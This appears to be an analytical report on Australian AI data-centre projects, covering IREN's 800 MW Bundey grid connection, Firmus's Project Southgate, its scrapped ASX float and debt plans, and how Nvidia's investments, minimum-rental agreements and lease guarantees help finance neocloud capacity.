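The connection should support the full 800 MW without network upgrades, according to Salivio (2026) in *IREN signs deal for 800MW South Australia data centre*. The Energy Mag's *IREN Secures Connection for 800MW AI Data Center in South Australia* rules out only the need for "immediate" upgrades. Both articles refer to upgrades to the shared grid, so IREN will still need its own transformers and lines from the substation to the campus.

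A signed connection agreement puts Bundey ahead of most proposed data centers. IREN has more than 35 GW of other projects worldwide that haven't reached this step, and it treats them as speculative. But the agreement covers only the right to connect and the work needed to do it. The site will have no power until ElectraNet and IREN build, test and energize (switch on) the equipment. The electricity itself normally requires a separate contract with a retailer or generator, even if it comes from the nearby wind farms that ESD News mentions in *US AI firm to build Australia's biggest data centre in SA*.

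Planning approval is a separate step. Particle.news' *IREN Secures Transmission Link for 800MW Bundey AI Data Center Campus* reported in June that construction and power delivery still depended on regulatory approvals and financing. Allens (2026), IREN's law firm on the agreement, called the campus "planned". IREN planned to begin early works, and Baxtel lists pre-construction planning and procurement as under way, with a first phase in 2028 and expansions through 2033. IREN expects construction to employ more than 500 people and the finished campus more than 200.

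IREN's two largest contracts, with Microsoft and Nvidia, won't fill Bundey because the capacity for both is at Childress. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-founder and joint chief executive, has said that Bundey could serve "global and regional AI demand", but that statement does not name a customer. Having one would make the campus much easier to finance. The 800 MW is the load on the grid connection, so roughly 640 to 730 MW would be available for computers after cooling and other overheads. At the price IREN paid for Microsoft's GPUs, filling that capacity would cost US$18 billion to US$21 billion, excluding the buildings.

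ESD News' headline about Australia's biggest data center is also premature. NEXTDC's plans for M5 in Melbourne are larger.

The table shows where Bundey fits among IREN's projects.

| Stage | Capacity worldwide | Capacity in Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating, September 30, 2026 | 93 MW for computers | None |
| Under construction | 0.8 GW | None identified |
| Grid power secured | More than 5 GW | 0.8 GW at Bundey |
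| Earlier stages | More than 35 GW | Not broken down |

The two 0.8 GW figures are easy to confuse. The capacity under construction is spread over several sites, and those that 金融界 names are all in Texas and British Columbia. IREN also aims to deliver about 0.8 GW worldwide in 2027, and the expansions it described for that year were at its existing Canadian sites.

### Could any of Bundey run by the end of 2027?

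Nvidia's September release mentioned Bundey under a headline about a 2 GW buildout by 2027, but the campus almost certainly won't be energized by then. IREN gives the energization date as "from 2028", which Nvidia's release left out, and grid connections are more often late than early.

IREN's record in Texas doesn't change this, although it shows that the company can build quickly. IREN broke ground on Horizon 1 at Childress in June 2025 and was commissioning the GPUs 14 months later. That puts commissioning in August 2026, which fits the annual results better than the November date in 金融界. The same report gives 18 months as the industry benchmark for the building alone. But Childress already had a working grid connection, and IREN had been mining bitcoin there since 2023, so the 14 months included no wait for power. Childress took about three years from energization to the first Horizon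 building, but that is too pessimistic a guide for Bundey because IREN was using the site for mining in the meantime.

At Bundey, IREN could build the first building while the grid work continues. To have it ready for power in January 2028, at Horizon 1's pace, IREN would have had to break ground in November 2026. If construction starts in mid-2027, the first building would be finished in about August 2028 at that pace, or at the end of the year at the industry benchmark. The second half of 2028 therefore seems a reasonable guess for the first working GPUs, assuming that approvals and funding arrive in time. The first stage may also be small, since one building the size of Horizon 1 would use less than a tenth of the grid connection.

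On-site generators could in principle power some computers before the grid connection is ready, as some American developers have done. But IREN's announced schedule depends on the grid, and the company would need equipment, fuel and probably further approvals to use generators this way by 2027.

Nvidia could still count Bundey toward its target if "land, power and shell" includes land with a signed connection agreement and buildings in progress. Bundey would then supply 40% of the 2 GW, even with no GPUs running there. If the target means working capacity, Bundey would contribute nothing, and CDC and NEXTDC might add roughly 700 MW, so the remaining 1.3 GW or so would have to come mainly from AirTrunk and Firmus.

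## Firmus and Project Southgate

In October 2025, Firmus announced plans for up to 1.6 GW of AI computing in Australia by 2028. A year later it had 42 MW running in the country, in a CDC-owned building in Melbourne, and 84 MW under construction in Tasmania. By then it had also lost CDC as its partner in the larger plan and withdrawn a US$5 billion share sale. Nvidia's 2027 target would need 1.3 GW on top of CDC's and NEXTDC's projects, and Firmus can therefore supply only a small part of it.

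### Origins in bitcoin mining

Oliver Curtis, his cousin Tim Rosenfield and his brother-in-law Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine bitcoin, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026). Curtis, now chief executive, owned 13.3% of the company in October 2026. About a decade earlier, he had served 12 months in prison for insider trading.

Mining computers need a lot of cooling, and the founders became interested in making it more efficient. After bitcoin prices fell, the company adapted its cooling technology for AI. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) dates the change to 2024. IREN had its own large grid connections from its years in mining, but Firmus leases both data centers it now runs.

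Firmus designs modular, liquid-cooled AI factories. The Tasmanian Government said they use up to 60% less energy than traditional data centers and cost up to half as much to build, according to W.Media's *Transformational Industry Coming To Northern Tasmania*. The energy claim can't be true of a whole site if the computers are the same. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads take a third of the power, so eliminating them entirely would save only 33%. The 60% may refer to cooling alone, or to a comparison with older computers. Firmus' *Australia's AI infrastructure program* gives a target PUE below 1.10, which is more plausible and close to what Nvidia assumes for DSX.

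News outlets disagree about where Firmus is based. Information Age puts the company's headquarters in Tasmania, while *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) puts them in Sydney. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, calls Firmus a Singapore company.

### What Firmus announced

Project Southgate began in Tasmania. In September 2025, Firmus raised A$330 million for a campus with 36,000 Nvidia GPUs in the north of the state, as Pollock (2025) reported in *Firmus Technologies raises $330m for renewable-powered 'AI factory'*. Nvidia was one of the investors.

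A month later, Firmus (2025) extended the project to the mainland through an alliance with CDC and Nvidia. CDC would provide data centers, and Firmus would fill them with GPUs. The first stage, costing A$4.5 billion, combined the Tasmanian campus with 18,500 GB300 GPUs in Melbourne, for a total of 150 MW. Further sites in Perth, Adelaide, Canberra and Sydney would bring the total to 1.6 GW by 2028, at a cost of up to A$73.3 billion, according to Startup Daily.

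The budget for the first stage now looks too low. The two sites would hold 54,500 GPUs. At the US$75,000 that IREN pays for each GPU and its associated equipment, these would cost US$4.1 billion, but the budget for the whole stage is US$2.9 billion. Firmus may have left some equipment out of its figure or expected lower prices. It seems to have expected later stages to cost more per megawatt, since the full plan comes to A$46 million per megawatt and the first stage to A$30 million.

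Invezz's *Nvidia and Firmus drive Australia's renewable-powered AI expansion* (2025) noted that the plan's 1.6 GW would also require significant upgrades to the grid's transmission capacity.

### The Australian sites

| Site | Capacity | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne, in a CDC data center | 42 MW | Running |
| St Leonards, Launceston | 84 MW | Under construction; Firmus expected to open it in early 2027 |
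| Later stages in northern Tasmania | Up to 400 MW for the whole campus, including the first stage | Planned |
| Bell Bay, north of Launceston | Not published | Planned, with two data halls |
| Wesley Vale, northwest Tasmania | Not published | Proposed |
| Canberra, Perth, Sydney, Adelaide and more in Melbourne | Most of the original 1.6 GW | No site identified |

#### Melbourne

The 42 MW figure comes from a broker's summary of the share offer, which Sean cites. Two other sources support it. Infratil, CDC's largest shareholder, said in October 2025 that Firmus was taking about 40 MW at a CDC site in Melbourne, with delivery starting by April 2026, according to NZX's *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (2025). Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated from satellite images and company disclosures that the site had 41 MW for computers, and listed it as operational by August 7.

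Firmus's only other working data center is in Singapore. Sean gives 46 MW as the total for both, which leaves about 4 MW for Singapore.

The Melbourne site is a success for Firmus, which went from announcement to a working cluster of about 18,400 GPUs in less than a year. But CDC had already built all or most of the hall, so Firmus has yet to show that it can build one.

#### St Leonards

Firmus is building the first data center of its own on a five-hectare site in St Leonards, a suburb of Launceston. The approved plans include two server halls and offices. At the Melbourne site's ratio of about 2.3 kW per GPU, 84 MW would be enough for the 36,000 GPUs in the original plan.

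The phrase "under construction" has described very different amounts of work on this project. Firmus already used it in its statement on Tasmania's new AI Factory Zone, which the state government had created by September 2025. In March 2026, Curtis said builders had put piles in the ground and would start on the slab the following week, according to ABC News' *Company behind Launceston AI factory signs energy contract with Hydro* (2026). He also said Firmus had signed an energy contract with the state-owned generator Hydro Tasmania.

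ABC News (2026) reported in June that Firmus expected the site to be operating early in 2027, which would be fast. Counting only from the start of slab work, St Leonards would be ready around June 2027 at the 14-month pace of IREN's Horizon 1 in Texas, or around October at the 18-month industry benchmark. Either date would meet Nvidia's target if the money for the GPUs arrives.

#### The other Tasmanian sites

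The public learned of the plans for Bell Bay and Wesley Vale in June 2026, when Tasmania's energy minister, Nick Duigan, answered questions from the Greens in a budget hearing. Firmus said at the time that it was still assessing sites.

Bell Bay is further along. Firmus plans to build on land once prepared for a pulp mill, and its FAQ, *Project Southgate Tasmania*, describes the power connections and road access as already in place. That could save a year or more of work, although a connection designed for a pulp mill may be too small for a large AI factory. In October, AAP counted two planned Firmus data centers in Tasmania, both of which had met local opposition.

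#### The end of the alliance with CDC

On October 6, 2026, CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, disclosed that CDC and Firmus had abandoned their plan to build AI data centers around Australia. Boorer said the companies were "misaligned". Curtis told Startup Daily that they had agreed on this "earlier this year", so the alliance lasted less than a year. Firmus still rents its Melbourne capacity from CDC.

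The split removed the most credible part of the national plan. CDC had land, grid connections and experience building in several cities. Firmus was still planning sites in Melbourne, Sydney, Perth and Canberra in June, but without CDC it would need another landlord or have to develop sites from scratch. A project without land or a grid connection in late 2026 has almost no chance of running by the end of 2027.

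The share offer was also based on a different set of projects. According to Sean, Firmus had five projects in Tasmania, Batam and Kuala Lumpur that would add 865 MW. None is on the Australian mainland. If Launceston accounts for 84 MW and Batam for 360 MW, the other three total about 420 MW, and at least one of them is in Malaysia. Even with the Melbourne site, Firmus's Australian capacity would therefore be less than 550 MW, about a third of the original 1.6 GW.

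Only St Leonards is likely to add to Nvidia's total by the end of 2027. The Melbourne site was already running when Nvidia made its announcement and is part of the 470 MW that CDC reports. The 84 MW at St Leonards is about 4% of 2 GW and would reduce the 1.3 GW gap to about 1.2 GW, most of which AirTrunk would have to fill.

### Customers and revenue

When Firmus announced the Melbourne site, it planned to serve Australian businesses, universities, government bodies and startups through its own cloud service, as Startup Daily reported. In March 2026 it instead signed a contract for about 18,400 GPUs with one unnamed "global technology firm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). The contract covers nearly all the GPUs originally planned for the site. Sean identifies the customer as Meta.

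The change made commercial sense because lenders prefer one large, creditworthy tenant to hundreds of small ones. But it left almost no capacity in Firmus's only Australian cluster for the local users the company had first described.

Firmus's other major customer is OpenAI. The two companies signed a multi-year deal in September, the day before Nvidia's announcement, but the computers will be in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI firm Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre* (2026).

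In the year to June 30, 2026, Firmus lost US$68.2 million on revenue of US$50.8 million. Sean, citing an ABC report on the accounts, writes that only US$1,327 of that revenue came from Australia. That seems very low for a company with 42 MW in Melbourne. At US$3 per GPU-hour, a customer using all 18,400 GPUs would owe about US$1.3 million a day, which would match Firmus's revenue for the year in five or six weeks. Either billing for Melbourne had barely started by June 30, or Firmus recorded the revenue in another country. If billing had barely started, Australian revenue should rise sharply in the current financial year.

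Firmus still expected to lose US$77 million in the half-year to December, according to The Star's *Australia's Firmus expects $77 million first-half loss* (2026). That is more than it lost in the whole previous year.

### The withdrawn share sale

The price that investors put on Firmus rose very quickly in the year before the sale.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | A$330 million | A$1.85 billion |
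| November 2025 | A$500 million | About A$6 billion |
| April 2026 | US$505 million | US$5.5 billion |
| August 2026 | A$2.85 billion | A$15 billion (US$10.5 billion) |
| October 2026 | A$7.1 billion (sought) | A$43.7 billion (US$30.6 billion) |

Firmus announced its November funding round in *Capital Raise to Expand Project Southgate Nationally* (2025). The American investment firm Coatue led the April round, according to Joshi's *Australian AI Startup Firmus Raises $505 Million in NVIDIA-Backed Round* (2026). Nvidia, Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street backed the August round.

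Firmus also increased the size of its planned float, from US$2 billion in April to up to US$5 billion in mid-September, according to *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026). It then set a price of A$11 a share. Morgan Stanley, one of the four banks managing the sale, had suggested the company could be worth US$65 billion to US$90 billion.

Firmus planned to reserve half the shares in its IPO for existing investors, as The Business Times reported in *Data centre operator Firmus said to plan allocating half of IPO* (2026). That left only about US$2.5 billion worth for new investors to buy. The banks told clients that interest was "well in excess of the offer size", but investors can withdraw early indications of interest. They also sometimes ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive fewer than they request.

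The sale fell apart in four days:

- On Tuesday, October 6, Boorer disclosed the end of the CDC alliance.
- By Wednesday night, the banks were considering a cut from A$11 to A$9 a share.
- On Thursday, newspapers reported a price of around A$8.25. Shares in Maas Group, a supplier that owns 3.2% of Firmus, fell by more than 20%.
- On Friday, October 9, Firmus withdrew the offer, two weeks before it was due to list.

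Even at A$8.25, Firmus would have been worth about A$33 billion, more than twice its valuation in August.

Firmus blamed "market volatility" for the scrapped IPO and said the available terms didn't reflect the strength of its business. But fund managers saw a problem with Firmus rather than with AI companies in general, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* (2026). The fund managers' account is more convincing, because the AI boom was still driving global markets at the time and the objections to Firmus were strong.

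Investors objected mainly to the price. Firmus had two leased data centers and had never built one. At A$11 a share, it would have been valued at about 600 times its previous year's revenue. Joseph Koh, a portfolio manager at Blackwattle Investment Partners who decided not to bid, said the price assumed "near flawless execution". *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026) also pointed to how much money AI infrastructure companies still need.

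The case for the higher price rested on the draft prospectus, which forecast annual earnings of US$5 billion within five years. US$30.6 billion is only about six times that. But Firmus planned to borrow around US$30 billion, according to The Queenslander, and at 8% the interest would be US$2.4 billion a year. If the US$5 billion was a forecast of earnings before interest, interest would take up almost half of it.

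The timing of the CDC news must have made things worse. In the same week that the banks were asking investors to trust Firmus's forecasts for five new projects, investors learned that a plan worth A$73.3 billion on paper had ended months earlier.

### Paying for chips before customers pay

Firmus can have a signed contract with a reliable customer and still run out of cash. Take a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with the US$75,000 price from IREN's contract and an assumed rent of US$3 per GPU-hour:

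1. The customer signs a take-or-pay contract worth US$263 million a year, but pays little or nothing yet.
2. Firmus orders US$750 million of equipment and makes a first payment, perhaps US$50 million, before anything ships.
3. The other US$700 million falls due around delivery.
4. Firmus installs and tests the cluster. For several months it pays rent and interest with no income from the GPUs.
5. The customer accepts the cluster and starts paying. Its rent takes almost three years to match the price of the equipment, before Firmus has covered any interest, space or electricity.

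A large prepayment from the customer makes this much easier. Microsoft's prepayment covered about a third of IREN's equipment costs. Borrowing is the other usual solution, but lenders normally want the owner to put in some of its own money first, because that money absorbs the initial losses if the project fails. The share sale would have supplied that money. Firmus had planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds on servers and their deployment in Tasmania and Southeast Asia.

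The most urgent bills are for the Batam campus in Indonesia. According to Sean, Firmus's audited accounts list a commitment to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for it, with prepayments of up to US$550 million due by December 2026. Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) reported that the failed share sale had put billions of dollars in chip commitments in doubt, citing records filed with the financial regulator.

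The US$550 million in prepayments is nearly 11 times Firmus's annual revenue, but Firmus raised about US$2 billion in August, after the period the accounts cover. Unless it has already spent most of that, it can probably make the prepayments, though the remaining US$7.75 billion is a much bigger problem.

The US$8.3 billion order is probably too small to fill the whole Batam campus. If each GPU and its associated equipment cost US$75,000, the order would cover about 110,000 GPUs, while Firmus has access to 170,000 through 2028. To cover all 170,000, the price would have to be about US$49,000 each.

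#### Blackstone's loan

In February, The Australian Financial Review (2026) reported that Firmus had arranged to borrow A$14 billion (about US$10 billion) from Blackstone and had ordered A$2 billion of Nvidia chips. If the order was for Melbourne's 18,400 GPUs, the price was about US$76,000 per GPU, almost exactly what IREN pays.

A debt facility of this kind is a limit on how much a company may borrow. The borrower usually draws on it in stages, once it has a customer contract and enough of its own money in a project. Firmus was looking for another US$7.5 billion of debt by September, mainly for Batam, which suggests it either couldn't use Blackstone's facility to buy those chips or had already assigned the facility to other projects.

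Blackstone has an unusually broad position in the Australian partnership. It lends to Firmus, owns shares in it, and leads the group that owns AirTrunk.

### How much has Firmus sold?

Reported totals for Firmus's contracts differ by more than US$50 billion. The directors' letter in the annual accounts gives US$19.4 billion of future contracts with big technology companies, according to Sean, while the offer document reportedly gave US$72.8 billion. In June, Firmus said it expected US$25 billion to US$30 billion from committed contracts over six years at Batam alone, according to The Business Times' *Australia's AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026).

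Sean notes only that the two main figures, US$72.8 billion and US$19.4 billion, come from different documents. Comparing them with Firmus's capacity helps narrow down why they differ. Firmus's running and planned sites total 911 MW, so US$72.8 billion over six years is about US$13 million per megawatt per year. IREN's AI business was earning about US$11 million per megawatt in September. US$72.8 billion is therefore roughly what Firmus would earn if it built every site and filled them all for six years. At US$13 million per megawatt per year, US$19.4 billion would account for only about 240 MW over the same period.

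The higher figure therefore probably includes expected revenue from capacity without a firm contract, or from options to extend. It could also include contracts Firmus signed after the directors' letter, such as OpenAI's, but those would have to cover nearly all the planned capacity to explain the whole gap. The Batam estimate is harder to reconcile with US$19.4 billion. The letter's figure may include only unconditional contracts, or exclude commitments from companies that aren't the final users, such as Nvidia, which signed an agreement with Firmus in June.

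US$19.4 billion is the safer figure for judging whether Firmus can repay its debts. It is still more than twice the cost of the Batam chips, though Firmus would receive it over several years and some of it comes from Melbourne.

### Borrowing after the failed sale

By late November, Firmus was discussing a debt package of up to about US$4 billion with banks and investors, down from the US$7.5 billion it had sought two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO* (2026). About US$1.5 billion would come from a bond, which Firmus hoped to issue by the end of the year. The rest would be a bank loan and mezzanine debt, which ranks behind the other two for repayment and normally pays a higher interest rate.

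The money is mainly for GB300s at Batam, which explains why the campus plans to use so little power per GPU.

At US$4 billion, the package covers less than half of the US$8.3 billion commitment, instead of the 90% it would have covered at US$7.5 billion. Firmus would need to raise the other US$4.3 billion from new shareholders, customer prepayments or more loans, or persuade Nvidia to accept a smaller or later order.

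At least two agencies have rated Firmus's bond BBB, which is investment grade. That is surprising for a company whose losses exceed its revenue. The agencies were probably rating the contracts behind the debt more than Firmus itself. The bond would last 69 months, slightly less than the six years of revenue Firmus has forecast from Batam, so customers could still be paying when it falls due.

Investors seem less confident than the rating agencies. They want a yield of around 8%. CDC, which has an equivalent rating from Moody's, paid about 6.1% on its six-year bonds, although the comparison isn't exact because those bonds were in Australian dollars. Interest on US$1.5 billion at 8% would be US$120 million a year, more than twice Firmus's latest annual revenue.

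According to Sean, some investors were due bonus shares if Firmus hadn't floated by November 30. Firmus missed that date, so unless those investors agreed to new terms, the delay has also reduced other shareholders' percentage stakes in the company.

None of the proposed debt is primarily for Australia. Equipping St Leonards with 36,000 GPUs would cost about US$2.7 billion at IREN's price, and the withdrawn share sale was supposed to fund part of that. Blackstone's loan may cover it, particularly if Firmus finds a customer like Meta for the site. If it doesn't, Firmus could finish the building in 2027 but have no GPUs to put in it.

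## How Nvidia helps to pay for the capacity

Nvidia helps some of its customers pay for data centers by buying their shares, promising to rent computing capacity from them or guaranteeing their leases. Firmus, Sharon AI and IREN have such arrangements with Nvidia. Only Sharon AI's arrangement is clearly paying for computers in Australia, and it covers less than 4% of the 2 GW target.

### How the support works

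When Nvidia buys new shares in a neocloud, the neocloud gets cash that it doesn't have to repay. It can spend the money on GPUs or use it as the owner's contribution that lenders want before they lend.

Nvidia also makes "AI cloud agreements", described in its filing for the quarter to July 26 (Nvidia, 2026). A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity on them for several years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. The agreement gives the neocloud a minimum revenue without limiting how much it can earn.

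In return, Nvidia takes part of the revenue above the floor. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said the guaranteed minimum satisfies the banks (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). She added that Nvidia gets "paid twice", through the hardware sale and its share of the rent.

A lease guarantee protects a landlord instead of a neocloud. In the largest example, Nvidia has guaranteed up to US$105 billion of lease and power payments on about 4.25 GW of computing at an OpenAI campus in Ohio. The guarantee for each phase of the campus generally takes effect when that phase's lease starts, and all of the guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively.

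Nvidia has also signed leases of about 15 years on data centers that it expects to pass on to other companies.

| Support | Who pays whom | Who loses if demand falls | Latest total found (US$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying shares | Nvidia pays the company | Nvidia and the other shareholders | 93.9 billion held on July 26 |
| Minimum rental | Nvidia pays the neocloud for capacity that other customers don't take | Nvidia | 32 billion on October 25 |
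| Revenue share | The neocloud pays Nvidia part of its rent above the minimum | Nvidia loses this income | Not published |
| Lease guarantee | The tenant pays the landlord; Nvidia pays if the tenant defaults | Nvidia up to the cap, then the landlord | Up to 118 billion on October 25 |
| Lease to pass on | Nvidia owes the landlord until another company takes over | Nvidia | 20 billion on July 26 |

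Adding these totals together would be misleading because Nvidia already owns the shares, whose value could rise or fall, while the guarantee total is the most it might have to pay. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

Nvidia's total guarantees rose by US$9.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Because the Ohio project still accounts for US$105 billion, the other guarantees must have grown from US$3.5 billion to about US$13 billion. It isn't clear whether any of them cover Australian leases.

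Nvidia's rental commitments to neoclouds fell from US$36 billion to US$32 billion over the same period, according to the Korean article *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (박, 2026). The fall could be a good sign, because a commitment shrinks when outside customers take the capacity. But Nvidia also said that it could reduce or cancel some commitments, so the fall doesn't prove that outside customers have taken its place.

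Nvidia also rents computing for its own work, including developing its Nemotron models. The financial research company Hudson Labs put Nvidia's cloud service commitments at US$29 billion in July, more than double the figure a year earlier. These commitments appear to be separate from the minimum rentals in the table.

### The Batam agreement

Firmus announced its agreement with Nvidia on June 29, 2026. Firmus will buy systems with 170,000 GPUs for the campus it is building in Batam, Indonesia, with the data center company DayOne. Deliveries should run from the first quarter of 2027 to the start of 2028. Firmus will then rent out the computing capacity, particularly to young AI companies.

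Nvidia will earn money from selling the systems and from a share of Firmus's cloud revenue, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Australia’s Firmus Technologies strikes AI access deal with Nvidia*. Stanciuc says the revenue-sharing partnership lasts eight years.

Firmus expects revenue of up to US$30 billion over the first six years. If all 170,000 GPUs ran for that whole period, this would be about US$3.36 per GPU-hour, close to the US$3.48 that ESDS agreed to pay Sharon AI. Since the GPUs will arrive over about a year, Firmus must be counting on a somewhat higher price.

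#### What does Nvidia guarantee?

The agreement probably includes a guarantee from Nvidia, although neither Murdoch nor Stanciuc mentions one, because it otherwise matches the structure Kress described, in which Nvidia receives a share of revenue in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. The timing also fits, since Nvidia's payments under its AI cloud agreements were due to start in the fiscal year that begins in February 2027, around the time of the first Batam deliveries.

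The minimum probably covers much less than the full US$30 billion. Nvidia's AI cloud agreements with all neoclouds totaled US$36 billion in July, and Sharon AI's agreement accounts for US$4.9 billion of that if Nvidia counts it in full. A US$30 billion guarantee for Firmus would leave only about US$1 billion for all other neoclouds, including the much larger American company CoreWeave.

A six-year minimum on all 170,000 GPUs would cost Nvidia US$20.7 billion at Sharon AI's guaranteed rate of US$2.32 per GPU-hour. That would fit within the total, but Nvidia may have guaranteed a lower rate or only some of the GPUs.

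#### How this helps customers with weak credit

Tim Rosenfield, Firmus's co-founder, told Reuters that the agreement would narrow the cost gap between large companies with excellent credit ratings and newer companies without them.

Suppose a startup wants 1,000 GPUs, which cost US$75 million with their associated equipment. A bank may doubt that the startup will exist in three years and refuse to lend to the neocloud against the startup's contract. The neocloud could instead ask the startup to prepay 45% to 55% of the cost, as IREN has with some recent customers. The startup would then need US$34 million to US$41 million before it could use any of the GPUs.

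With a guaranteed minimum, the bank can rely on Nvidia to rent the GPUs if the startup stops paying. The neocloud can then borrow on better terms and ask the startup for a smaller deposit. Nvidia doesn't have to lend to the startup or promise to pay its debts.

The saving on interest is small. IREN paid three percentage points more to borrow when its customers didn't have investment-grade ratings. If the average debt is half the GPU's price, that difference comes to about 13 US cents an hour, or 4% of an hourly rent of US$3.36. The main benefit to a startup is probably that it can get a cluster at all.

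According to 박, a neocloud must raise the money for its equipment and put the data center into operation before Nvidia's minimum rental commitment takes effect. Firmus therefore still has to finance its US$8.3 billion chip order, although lenders can take Nvidia's promised payments into account. Such a promise would help explain the investment-grade ratings for Firmus's planned bond.

None of the Batam capacity counts toward Australia's 2 GW, but it could affect Firmus's Australian plans. Profits from Batam could help to pay for GPUs in Launceston, and a shortage of money in Batam could delay them.

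### Nvidia's money in the Australian partners

#### Firmus

Nvidia owns shares in Firmus from funding rounds that included other investors, so the published totals don't show how much Nvidia itself put in.

#### Sharon AI

Nvidia's guarantee to Sharon AI, at least US$4.88 billion for up to 40,000 GPUs, works out to US$122,000 per GPU over six years. That can be compared with a rough estimate of Sharon AI's costs:

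- At the US$75,000 that IREN pays for a GPU and its equipment, the total with interest, space and electricity would be about US$129,000. Nvidia's minimum would cover 95% of it.
- At the US$50,000 assumed earlier for Sharon AI, the total would be about US$98,000, and the minimum would leave a surplus of about a quarter.

Nvidia's rate therefore seems close to Sharon AI's costs. This is a sensible way to set a minimum, because it protects lenders but still gives Sharon AI a strong reason to find other customers.

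At 1.8 kW each, 40,000 GPUs need about 72 MW. That equals more than half of the 129 MW Sharon AI had under contract in November, but it is a very small part of the national target.

#### IREN

Nvidia has the right to invest up to US$2.1 billion in IREN. It also has a separate US$3.4 billion contract to rent computing from IREN in Texas as an ordinary customer.

Nvidia doesn't have to use its right to buy IREN shares, so IREN can't rely on it to fill the US$6 billion gap in its spending plans. Such rights usually fix a price per share, and the holder has little reason to use them when the shares trade below that price. If Nvidia's right works this way, the money is most likely to arrive when the share price is high and IREN could easily raise money elsewhere, which would make it a poor source of emergency funding for Bundey.

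#### The other five partners

Nvidia's September announcement doesn't mention an investment in CDC, NEXTDC, AirTrunk, Megaport or ResetData. The three landlords have other sources of money.

Some of Nvidia's support may reach the landlords indirectly. NEXTDC rents space to Sharon AI, and CDC rents space to Firmus, so any Nvidia payments that helped either tenant through a bad year would also help it pay its rent.

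### Is Nvidia financing its own sales?

Critics call this kind of support "circular financing". In the simplest case, Nvidia invests US$1 billion in a neocloud, which spends it on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia reports US$1 billion of revenue and still owns the shares, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for any computing. If Nvidia did this often enough, demand for AI would look higher from its sales than it really was, and those sales would drop when Nvidia stopped investing.

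Nvidia's investments are large enough to make this a reasonable concern. It spent US$42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, equal to 24% of its revenue in that period. Some of that money went to AI labs and other companies that had other expenses and would have bought Nvidia's GPUs anyway. The proportion of sales that depended on Nvidia's money must therefore be lower than 24%, unless the investments also enabled the companies to borrow a lot.

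The minimum rentals total US$32 billion over several years. Nvidia sold more than that in its latest quarter, when sales of data center products to AI clouds and to industrial and enterprise customers came to US$47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Kress rejected the criticism in August. She said that independent lenders and investors assess every neocloud deal on its merits, and that the growth of the leading AI labs "isn't limited by their technology or customer demand" but by a shortage of computing. This defends the labs better than it defends the neoclouds. An outside lender may approve a neocloud deal mainly because Nvidia guarantees the revenue, and its approval would then be weak evidence of demand.

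A better test is how much of a neocloud's computing outside customers have agreed to pay for:

| Company | Total contracts (US$ billion) | Nvidia's part | Main outside customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IREN | 20.3 | 17% | Microsoft, AI developers |
| Sharon AI | 9.6 | 51% | ESDS, an AI lab, a technology company |
| Firmus | 19.4 to 72.8, depending on the document | Not published | Meta (as reported), OpenAI |

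IREN passes this test easily. Microsoft accounts for nearly half of IREN's contracts and can pay from the profits of its other businesses. Sharon AI's case is mixed because Nvidia has promised just over half the revenue. Firmus has strong customers, but Nvidia has invested in one of them, OpenAI, so the rent OpenAI pays isn't entirely independent of Nvidia's money.

Current prices are evidence against the claim that Nvidia is inventing demand. Sharon AI's prices rose during 2026, and IREN rented out four-year-old H100 GPUs at twice the price of an earlier contract. Neither would be likely if neoclouds had many GPUs they couldn't rent out.

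The criticism is stronger as a warning about what would happen if demand fell. Nvidia would sell fewer GPUs, its shares in neoclouds would lose value, and it would owe more under its minimum rentals and guarantees, all at the same time.

Bond investors have already reacted to this risk. In July, reports appeared that Nvidia might guarantee as much as US$250 billion for OpenAI. The yearly cost of five-year insurance against a default by Nvidia then rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to a fund manager whom Gerut quotes.

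Nvidia could absorb heavy losses, since its net income was US$65.3 billion in the latest quarter. The neoclouds have far less room for error.

### When is the arrangement sound?

Take a neocloud that buys 10,000 GPUs and their equipment for US$750 million, of which US$600 million goes to Nvidia. It puts in US$150 million of its own money and borrows the rest at 8%, repaying the loan in equal installments over six years. Its yearly costs are:

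- US$130 million for the loan
- US$60 million for space and electricity

Nvidia guarantees Sharon AI's rate of US$2.32 per GPU-hour for six years, or US$203 million a year, and takes a quarter of any revenue above that amount. At its current gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia makes a gross profit of US$450 million on the original sale. Nvidia's shares of the extra revenue and of the purchase price are both assumptions.

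The table shows three possible outcomes. When the market price is below the minimum, the neocloud rents all the capacity to Nvidia, which resells what it can.

| US$ million a year, unless stated | Strong demand | Weak demand | No demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market price per GPU-hour | US$3.50 | US$1.50 | None |
| Paid by outside customers | 307 | 131 | 0 |
| Nvidia's gain or loss on the computing | +26 | −72 | −203 |
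| Left for the neocloud after costs | 91 | 13 | 13 |
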